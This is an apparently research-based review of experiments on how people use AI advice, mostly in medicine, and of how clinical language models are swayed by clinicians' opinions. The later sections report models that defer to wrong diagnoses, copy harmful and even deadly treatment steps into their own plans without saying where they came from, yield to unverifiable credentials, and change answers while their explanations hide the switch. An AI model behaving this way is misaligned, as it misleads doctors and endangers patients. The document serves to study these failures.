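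Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the attention signal alone, while novices gained less from it. A flag is therefore less useful than correct advice, especially for people who cannot find the answer themselves. The experiment does not show how well a flag protects against wrong advice, because the chess program's recommendations were extremely accurate. A flag contains no answer to copy, but a mistaken flag can still waste time or make someone doubt a good decision.

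### Options to consider and options to avoid

A direct recommendation did better than expected when the advice was less reliable. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the AI's choices appeared better than the treating clinicians', but this advantage disappeared for patients who had many abnormal test results or whose plausible treatments differed widely.

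They then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six such complex cases. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 possible combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI showed each physician a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. A panel of five specialists had rated every combination beforehand without seeing the AI's output.

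| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| Options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from having no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had designed the less directive formats to protect physicians' own reasoning.

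Physicians shown the single recommendation chose the AI's exact plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The quality of the advice did affect how often they chose a neighbouring plan, such as one with the same amount of fluid but a different drug decision. The share of neighbouring plans fell from 49% to 21% when the advice was good and rose from 26% to 39% when it was poor. The rise alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were top-rated far more often than more distant ones.

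Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. However, the pattern may depend on the six patients, because the cases with poor advice were different from those with good advice, and in some of them a better plan may have been close to the AI's. Physicians would find it harder to adapt a recommendation that was wrong in every respect.

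Physicians showed less sign of such adjustment with the other formats. Those who saw options to consider picked one of them 39% of the time, compared with 16% without advice, and they picked poor options about as readily as good ones. When the AI wrongly told physicians to avoid good treatments, the share choosing those treatments fell from 16% to 4%. In AI validation, an objection that names no alternative works much like advice to avoid an option. If the objection is false, the doctor may give up a good plan without another to compare it with.

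The chess and sepsis results are compatible. In chess, the recommendation was right, but its harm appeared on later moves. Each sepsis case ended after one decision, so a similar harm would not have appeared.

### Explanations

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make an AI more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations are commonly proposed as a way to help people tell good advice from bad. For example, if an AI highlights the part of a scan behind its diagnosis, a radiologist can look there and judge whether anything is wrong.

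In one of these experiments, with radiologists reading mammograms, heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to cause overdiagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The heatmaps thus seem to have made them more likely to accept the AI's output whether it was right or wrong, although the overall differences between groups were not significant. The review also reports that complicated explanations added to people's mental workload, while very simple ones left them most vulnerable to wrong recommendations.

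Romeo and Conti included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance and left out conference papers, so their selection may favour cases where explanations failed. But the broader 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

One reason may be that an explanation has opposing effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants, who were not professionals, to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

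Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. When the analysis controlled for trust in the AI and how much responsibility participants assigned to it, those who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. But they also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with accepting more false objections.

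| Association with perceived transparency, in standardised units | False objections accepted |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

The total for true objections was also +0.17. Matschak and colleagues emphasise the increase in harmful reliance, because the separate paths were significant only for false objections. But the equal totals suggest, more simply, that people who found the AI clearer followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

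The evidence that explanations caused this is weak. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but participants reported their sense of transparency, trust and responsibility afterwards, so people already inclined to follow the AI may have given higher ratings for all three. Seeing an explanation correlated at only 0.11 with accepting false objections and 0.04 with accepting true ones, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200.

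### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning takes less work to produce than an explanation and can be the same for every case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants, none recruited as medical professionals. The participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all with the same mix of cells.

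| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| AI, told "80% correct" | 20% | – | – |
| AI, told "20% wrong" | 13% | – | – |
| AI, general warning of errors and bias | – | 17% | 32% |
| No AI | – | – | 4% |

The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. In the first experiment, people who learned that 20% of recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the task than uninformed people. "80% correct" gives the same information, and the choice of wording may matter, but the difference between the two informed groups could easily be due to chance.

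Where the warnings worked, they seem to have reduced acceptance only of wrong output. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with and without a warning. However, the task was so easy that they would have got nearly all of those samples right even if they had ignored the AI. A warning could do more harm in a difficult task, where someone who doubts a correct recommendation may miss the diagnosis.

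Uninformed participants in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed more of its wrong recommendations than the other groups did. They may have recognised that it made mistakes without identifying which samples it got wrong.

People also kept making the AI's errors after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this carry-over, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the conclusion is less secure for this experiment than for the second, where the general warning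 worked throughout.

A warning may help mainly when it leads people to check. In a personnel-selection experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who were told that the AI could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Stressing people's responsibility for the decision did not significantly increase checking.

### Making people reason for themselves

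Another approach is to make people think before they can use the AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with laypeople: showing the AI's answer only on request, only after the person had recorded their own, or only after a delay. Romeo and Conti report that people with these designs accepted fewer wrong answers than people who simply saw the AI's answer with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. When the AI was right, both kinds of design worked about equally well.

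This is better evidence of selective protection than exists for most other remedies, but it comes from all three designs combined. Recording an answer first has had mixed results in later experiments, as described in the previous section. Participants also found the designs more demanding and trusted them less, and they tended to perform worst with the designs they liked best. A hospital that chose an AI system based on doctors' preferences could therefore pick one that protects patients less.

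An AI can also respond to a person's reasoning instead of offering a solution. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built two assistants for a simulated investment task. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked the user to write down a plan with reasons, then inserted comments on risks and gaps into that plan, generally without recommending specific funds. ExtendAI closely resembles the critiquing programs of the 1980s.

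Twenty-one people used both assistants. They had investing knowledge but were not recruited as finance professionals. They spent about 17 minutes on the task and looked up 20 funds with ExtendAI, compared with 9 minutes and 13 funds with RecommendAI. With RecommendAI, 45% of their trades followed its suggestions. With ExtendAI, 23% of their trades departed from the plan they had written, though some of these changes may have been second thoughts unrelated to the AI.

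Portfolios were spread slightly more evenly across countries with ExtendAI and across industries with RecommendAI. More people reported new insights from RecommendAI (67%) than from ExtendAI (52%), and participants were about evenly split on which assistant they preferred. There were too few participants to be confident in any of these differences. Because the experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, it also cannot show whether ExtendAI makes people less likely to accept wrong output, right output or both.

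An experiment with pilots, cited by Reicherts and colleagues, comes closer to answering this. One version of the AI recommended an airport. Another pointed out relevant information, such as constraints at nearby airports, while the pilots worked out a choice themselves. The pilots accepted this continuous support more readily than the recommendations and over-relied on it less often. Because this result concerns over-reliance, it does not show how much the pilots would have gained from following correct recommendations.

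An AI that comments on a plan can find a gap in the reasoning that a bare diagnosis would not reveal. But it also sees the person's arguments before forming a judgement, so those arguments can influence it.

### The cost of making a correction

People who notice an AI's error may still let it stand if correcting it takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2026 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They compared each figure with a table, a task that required no professional judgement, and either accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong. Some also had to type in a correction for each figure they flagged.

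This extra step led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. Removing it should help people reject wrong output, but could also lead them to object to more correct output, because people who are unsure can flag a figure without extra work. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

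Early experience with the AI did not matter much either. Some participants were shown only errors in the first three tables and others were shown none, yet both groups performed about equally well afterwards. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, students who had seen an early failure accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses later. The results may differ because people who overlook early errors have no reason to become more careful.

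Many AI checks in medicine would create extra work for doctors who disagree with the AI. If the AI confirms a diagnosis, the doctor can simply continue, but rejecting an objection may require a written reason. Matschak and colleagues propose the reverse, asking people to justify changing their initial judgement on the AI's advice. A doctor would then be less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after a false objection, but also less likely to correct a wrong one after a true objection. This approach would be a poor choice for clinicians like those in the knee MRI task described earlier, who already rejected 84% of true objections.

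## Tests of whether the AI judges independently of the person

Steering, the influence of a doctor's diagnosis on the AI that checks it, weakens the check. If the AI drops objections it would have raised on the evidence alone, it confirms more of the doctor's mistakes. An AI that always agreed would never raise a false objection, but the doctor would learn nothing from its agreement. Researchers can measure steering more easily in an AI than in a human colleague because they can run the same model on the same case with and without the doctor's answer, and no memory carries over between runs.

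Everett and colleagues' trial comparing the two orders of judging also produced early evidence of steering. The team instructed the AI, a version of GPT-4, to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the AI was not doing this, so the team examined 29 cases from each group, with the same mix of patients in both.

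When the AI had not seen any physician's answers, its list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had named for the same patient in only 1 case (3%). When it had seen the answers, this happened in 14 cases (48%). For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 7 cases (24%) to 15 (52%). The difference for diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference for next steps is less certain.

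This analysis does not show that the AI's advice got worse. The AI listed five diagnoses and the physicians only three, so it could repeat all of theirs and still add two of its own. The researchers also did not count how many of the repeated diagnoses were wrong. But 97% of the physicians who decided first said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list. Some of them may have been reassured because the AI repeated their diagnoses.

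### The same cases with and without a clinician's opinion

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested a later model, GPT-4o, on the trial's cases. They took 67 sets of physicians' answers from the trial and ran the model 20 times on each, with and without the physician's answers. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8% of runs without those answers and 79% of runs with them.

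Their main experiment used 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between January 2024 and January 2026. The researchers cut each case off before the discussion of what was wrong with the patient. They then tested 21 configurations of 8 models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Several configurations of the same model differed only in how much reasoning it could generate before answering. Each configuration worked through every case 20 times under three conditions:

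- **Case alone.** The model saw only the patient's details.
- **Expert reasoning.** The model also saw the diagnoses that the journal's clinicians had considered, including the right one, and the steps they had taken to reach it.
- **Misleading reasoning.** The model saw the same diagnoses without the right one, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

Whenever a clinician's reasoning was present, the instructions told the model to make its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

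Expert reasoning raised the share of runs in which the model listed the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every configuration improved. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. It was close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro but 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

Part of the models' gain from expert reasoning comes from repeating the expert's diagnoses. The right diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model that copied the list would have improved without any reasoning. The models did adopt much of the list, with the share of runs that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rising from 66% to 94%. Lopez and colleagues say their design cannot separate copying from better reasoning.

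For AI validation, the loss matters more than the gain, because a clinician who has already thought of the right diagnosis has less need of the check. Steering did harm when the clinician had missed the right diagnosis, which is when the check has to work. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a fall in s as large as GPT-4o's loss would raise the number of false confirmations from 20 to about 50. This estimate is approximate, because leaving the right diagnosis off the list is only roughly the same as failing to object.

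Real clinicians could sway the models more than the misleading list did, because the list left out the right diagnosis without arguing against it and included only diagnoses that experts had considered. Some models may also have been trained on the published cases, which would have helped them keep the right answer. But these cases are unusually hard, and models may be harder to sway on routine ones.

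The misleading condition also included 246 next steps that clinicians had rated as harmful, on a scale from mild harm to causing or hastening death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps in the most severe category in at least one of its 20 runs. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. In 14 of the 21 configurations, the repetition rate fell steadily as the harm became more serious, so most models were not copying steps regardless of harm.

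The model's output included the repeated steps as part of its own plan, without indicating their source. A doctor who had proposed a risky procedure would see it again in what looked like an independent opinion. Lopez and colleagues consider this repetition harder to detect than open agreement, since a doctor who reads "I agree with you" at least knows that the AI has taken her view into account.

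### Arguments, credentials and track records

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a final diagnosis, then had a simulated clinician disagree with it. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Right diagnoses lost from its list after misleading reasoning (points) | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
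|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 17.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 11.7 | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 3.9 | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 10.4 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 1.7 to 4.4 | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA changed their diagnoses in response to almost any argument. GPT-4o abandoned the right diagnosis 79% of the time even when the alternative was one no expert would have considered. With reasoning, GPT-5 kept nearly all of its right diagnoses but also about three-quarters of its wrong ones. Of the models in the table, GPT-5 without reasoning differed most in how it responded to right and wrong arguments. That comparison is rough because the cases a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder.

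Most models gave up a right diagnosis more often when the clinician explained a wrong alternative than when the clinician merely asserted it. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up 46% of its right diagnoses after an explanation and 17% after a bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, giving up 43% after an explanation and 74% after a bare assertion. If a hospital sent its AI only the doctor's diagnosis, without the reasons, GPT-5 would therefore give up fewer right diagnoses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give up more.

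*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases. The researchers varied the information the model received about the physician. In one test, the model saw a physician's answer either with no track record or with a statement that the physician had been right on all nine previous cases and the model had been right on none.

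| | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician with no stated record** | | | |
| Model's wrong answers corrected by a right physician | 23% | 30% | 32% |
| Model's right answers lost to a wrong physician | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| **Physician with a perfect record** | | | |
| Model's wrong answers corrected by a right physician | 59% | 33% | 70% |
| Model's right answers lost to a wrong physician | 12% | 5% | 11% |

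The first row shows the opposite failure to steering. When a physician with no stated record had the right answer, the models kept between 68% and 77% of their own wrong answers. This is clearly a fault in a consultation that has to end with a single answer, but less clearly one in AI validation. A model that keeps its wrong answer raises a false objection, which the doctor can reject. If it gives way instead, it only returns the doctor's own opinion to her as confirmation. A bare answer from an unknown physician is also weak evidence, so an independent checker should give it little weight.

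A model that keeps its answer does more damage when the doctor has given it evidence against that answer, and GPT-5 with reasoning often kept its answer in such cases. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports tests of another system, a clinical AI that made a series of decisions about each patient. Feedback repaired its errors only when it included clinical content. Such feedback repaired nearly three-quarters of first errors, but many of those repairs led to a new potentially unsafe decision later in the case.

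A claim that the doctor had a perfect record made both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 much more willing to change their answers, although they could not verify it. If the claim were true, some deference would be sensible, since Claude Sonnet 5 alone was right on only 81% of the questions. But good doctors also make mistakes, and a model that defers to them will confirm more of those mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues also invented plausible arguments for wrong answers, and these overturned about 30% of the models' right answers. With GPT-4o, a sound explanation mattered more than rank. A medical student who gave one corrected 58% of the model's errors, compared with 36% for a specialist who gave none. Some other influences had no medical justification. For example, GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer in 6.4% of disagreements when the physician came from the United States and 4.3% when the physician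 came from Cameroon.

Claimed expertise had a larger effect in *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven models and 1,035 cases. Each model made a diagnosis from the full evidence and was then told that either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' version, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. In a stricter test with GPT-5-mini, where only the description of the source changed, accuracy was 65% with clinicians and 72% with neighbours.

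Training on medical text did not stop models from deferring more to clinicians than to neighbours. On one set of skin cases, Med42-70B, a model built for medicine, was right 72% of the time after advice from neighbours and 14% after advice from clinicians. Trusting clinicians more is reasonable, but neither group gave the model new evidence. Most of the seven models were fairly small, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so the effect may not be the same size in stronger models.

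### Imaging agents given false findings

An AI agent can gather information for itself, for instance by calling a separate program to analyse an X-ray. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested how such agents respond to false information. In August 2026 they gave four Claude models 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an analysis tool it could call or in a message quoting a radiologist.

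| Model | Gave up a right answer after the tool's false finding | Gave up a right answer after the radiologist's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The newer models resisted the tool much better, but all four usually followed the radiologist. Roy and colleagues had expected the source of the advice to make no difference, because an earlier experiment had found that clinicians did equally badly with wrong advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

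The word "radiologist" may not have made the difference, because the two kinds of finding were also delivered differently. The radiologist's finding was a message in the conversation, so the model may have treated it as the user's own claim, while the tool's finding was computer output that appeared only if the model called the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, and the count above includes these as successful resistance. Claude Opus 5 seems to have resisted false findings partly by ignoring the tool, since it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. The experiment was also a small pilot, with far fewer cases than the 251 the researchers had planned.

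The agents' explanations did not show that their answers had changed. On one chest X-ray, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm had their normal domed shape. After it was given the radiologist's false finding, it reported that the dome was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". When the agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, their explanations almost never mentioned a conflict, and most cited the image as their basis. A doctor who asked such an agent to justify its agreement would get a description of the image that matched her mistake.

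### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, is one possible cause of steering. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that it probably comes from how developers train such models.

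Under the proposed mechanism, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce the kind of answer that gets high ratings. People tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, so the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. In their 2025 account of the trial, Everett and colleagues suggested this as a reason why GPT-4 repeated the physicians' diagnoses. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), found that training models to be warmer can make them affirm more of users' false beliefs.

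A rival account holds that models give too much weight to anything they read, whoever wrote it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this account in October 2026 on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They added a false claim to general-knowledge questions that the models could answer correctly. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's.

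The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If the models were agreeing to please the reader, they should have agreed less when the user would not see the answer. The false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against that explanation. The agreement could still come from training, because a habit learned from human ratings could persist when no human is reading.

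The two accounts point to different remedies. If sycophancy came only from seeking approval, developers could reduce it without making models less responsive to evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy and responsiveness to evidence rose and fell together. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Claude Opus 5 also missed many useful corrections. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to follow credible sources.

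How often a model defers to the user varies widely between tests. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user's suggestion 78% of the time in these tests and abandoned 13 of its 15 right answers in favor of the supposed radiologist's. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, it abandoned only 2% of its right answers for a wrong physician's suggestion. Shapira and colleagues had picked the most tempting wrong option for each question, while Zhu and colleagues averaged over all the wrong options, which may explain part of the difference. On moral advice, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* found almost no deference in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemini 3.7 Flash. A hospital would have to test a model on its own cases, with diagnoses worded as its doctors word them.

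Such a test also needs a comparison without disagreement, because models sometimes change their answers without it. Amoei and colleagues note that repeated runs on identical input can give inconsistent answers. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models rated their confidence in each diagnosis and then continued the conversation with a patient. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had given its highest rating even when the patient did not object. MedGemma-27B dropped only 1.9% of its highest-rated diagnoses when the patient did not object, but 27% when the patient simply disagreed and 31% when the patient named another illness. Almost all of MedGemma's changes after the patient disagreed were therefore responses to the patient. A count of changed answers alone could not have shown whether the same was true of GPT-5.6 Luna.

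### Remedies applied to the model

Letting GPT-5 and Qwen3-80B reason before answering made them less vulnerable to misleading input, but also more resistant to the clinician's input when it was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent trend in its vulnerability to misleading input.

In a more favourable result, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a user challenges an answer without giving reasons, a model is better able to correct its own mistakes if it has room to write before replying. The two results may be compatible, because a model that reasoned at length before its first answer has already caught the errors that more thought would reveal, and the remaining errors may be the ones it is most confident about.

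A second remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that recur. Lopez and colleagues discarded every next step that appeared in half or fewer of a model's 20 runs. On average, the models repeated 32% of the deadliest steps at least once, and 5% remained after filtering. For mildly harmful steps, the share fell from 58% to 22%. The filter kept 73% of the helpful steps that experts had suggested.

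These figures overstate the filter's benefit over ordinary use, because a doctor would run the model once and see fewer harmful steps than appear across 20 runs. The filter also removes only steps that the model copies inconsistently, so it did not remove the 30% of the deadliest steps that GPT-4o repeated in most of its runs.

Stating the clinician's doubts took fewer resources and worked well on diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input for GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models then listed the right diagnosis about as often after misleading reasoning as alone, or slightly more often, and they kept the gains from expert reasoning. A prompt describing the user as an inexperienced clinician had similar effects.

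These prompts were less reliable against the most dangerous advice. Across the three models, they cut the share of mildly harmful steps that the models repeated at least once from 53% to 21%. For the deadliest steps, they cut that share only from 30% to 24%, and one of the prompts increased it with GPT-5.

A doctor who is confidently wrong will not say she is unsure, so the software would have to add that statement to every case. The AI might then dispute more correct decisions. The experiment could not detect this because it counted how often the model's list included the right diagnosis, not how often the model objected to a correct diagnosis.

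The imaging experiment similarly tested telling models to check automated findings against the image. With this instruction, the share of correct answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned in favor of the tool's fell from 83% to 50%, and the share that Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned fell from 20% to zero. There were so few cases that these improvements could be due to chance. The researchers did not try the instruction on the radiologist's findings, which had misled the newer models far more than the tool's had.

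The surest way to keep the doctor's answer from influencing the AI is to withhold it until the AI has recorded its own. Instructing GPT-4 to ignore an answer it had already received did not keep its judgment independent. The software can instead send the case alone, save the AI's answer and only then compare it with the doctor's diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's view first when a model is highly conformist. The doctor can still decide before seeing that view, so both judgments can be independent.

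*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) shows why it is better to keep the earlier answer. In its experiment, three AI agents answered medical questions, read a shared report of their analyses and answered again. They then agreed more often, but their agreement became little better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but 58–63% if one had disagreed at first. The tests used three models with freely available weights.

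Withholding the doctor's diagnosis may not be enough to make the AI's judgment independent, because her notes also contain her opinion. Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes a *Lancet Digital Health* study in which errors in realistic discharge notes fooled 20 language models more often than errors in social media conversations did. In the chest-pain case, a note reading "pain on movement, consistent with muscle strain" would reveal the doctor's diagnosis to the AI even if the software removed the diagnosis itself. Removing the notes would also remove her examination findings, which may be the only evidence against a clot. The software would have to pass on her observation about the pain but withhold her interpretation, and doctors often write both in the same sentence.

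## Trials and observation in clinics and screening programmes

AI Consult is an AI system that checks consultations at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, instead of doctors. The system reads the clinicians' notes, which mix observations with interpretations. Researchers have tested it in a study of nearly 40,000 visits and in a randomised trial.

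### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes typing in one of the main fields, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

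- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Officers had to request feedback from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs in the background of every visit. Only a red alert interrupts the officer, as in passive support, but the tick also makes each approval visible, as in active support. Penda added the tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. The tick removes the ambiguity of silence seen in the laboratory, but it also gives officers an explicit false confirmation whenever the system misses a problem.

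Penda also changed when the check runs. In early tests, the AI reviewed the record only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The current version checks each field as the officer completes it, so there is less to undo. However, the AI still sees the officer's diagnosis before judging it, and in tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o was among the models most swayed by clinicians' opinions. Some green ticks may therefore repeat the officer's view.

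### Fewer errors once clinics promoted the tool

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month | Reduction with AI in the main period |
|---|---|---|
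| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, the AI prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. These figures imply that officers without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Korom and colleagues found that this was because officers with the AI left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as the other officers, whose records the software checked in a "shadow mode" that hid the alerts.

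Penda then began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the officers, and managers showed each officer how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the AI and stayed at 40% among those without it. Promotion may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also fixed a fault that delayed the AI's responses.

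Ranking officers by unresolved alerts also rewards them for clearing alerts, which they can sometimes do by adding a sentence to the notes instead of changing the treatment. Officers with the AI wrote longer notes, and the physicians who rated the visits saw only the records, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Among officers who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the AI's first response in any field was red fell from 45% to 35%. These officers may have learned to give better care, or just to write notes that avoid red responses.

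OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

The ratings also give a rare estimate of how often an AI's approval is wrong in ordinary care. This table combines both groups' visits, including those where the officer could not see the colour.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
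|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were therefore less likely with a green tick, but still far from rare. Some may be differences of opinion between the officer and the rater. For the choice of tests, the colours did not predict errors, which occurred in 31% of green cases and 29% of red ones.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose officer did not have the AI. Running in shadow mode, where the officer could not see its output, the AI had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer did have the AI. It had recommended giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw the alert. In three other cases the AI failed to suggest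 a safer alternative, including one in which an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice created a new risk. But staff report only the events they notice, and they may not trace a patient's later illness to a wrong suggestion that the officer accepted.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the AI improved patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

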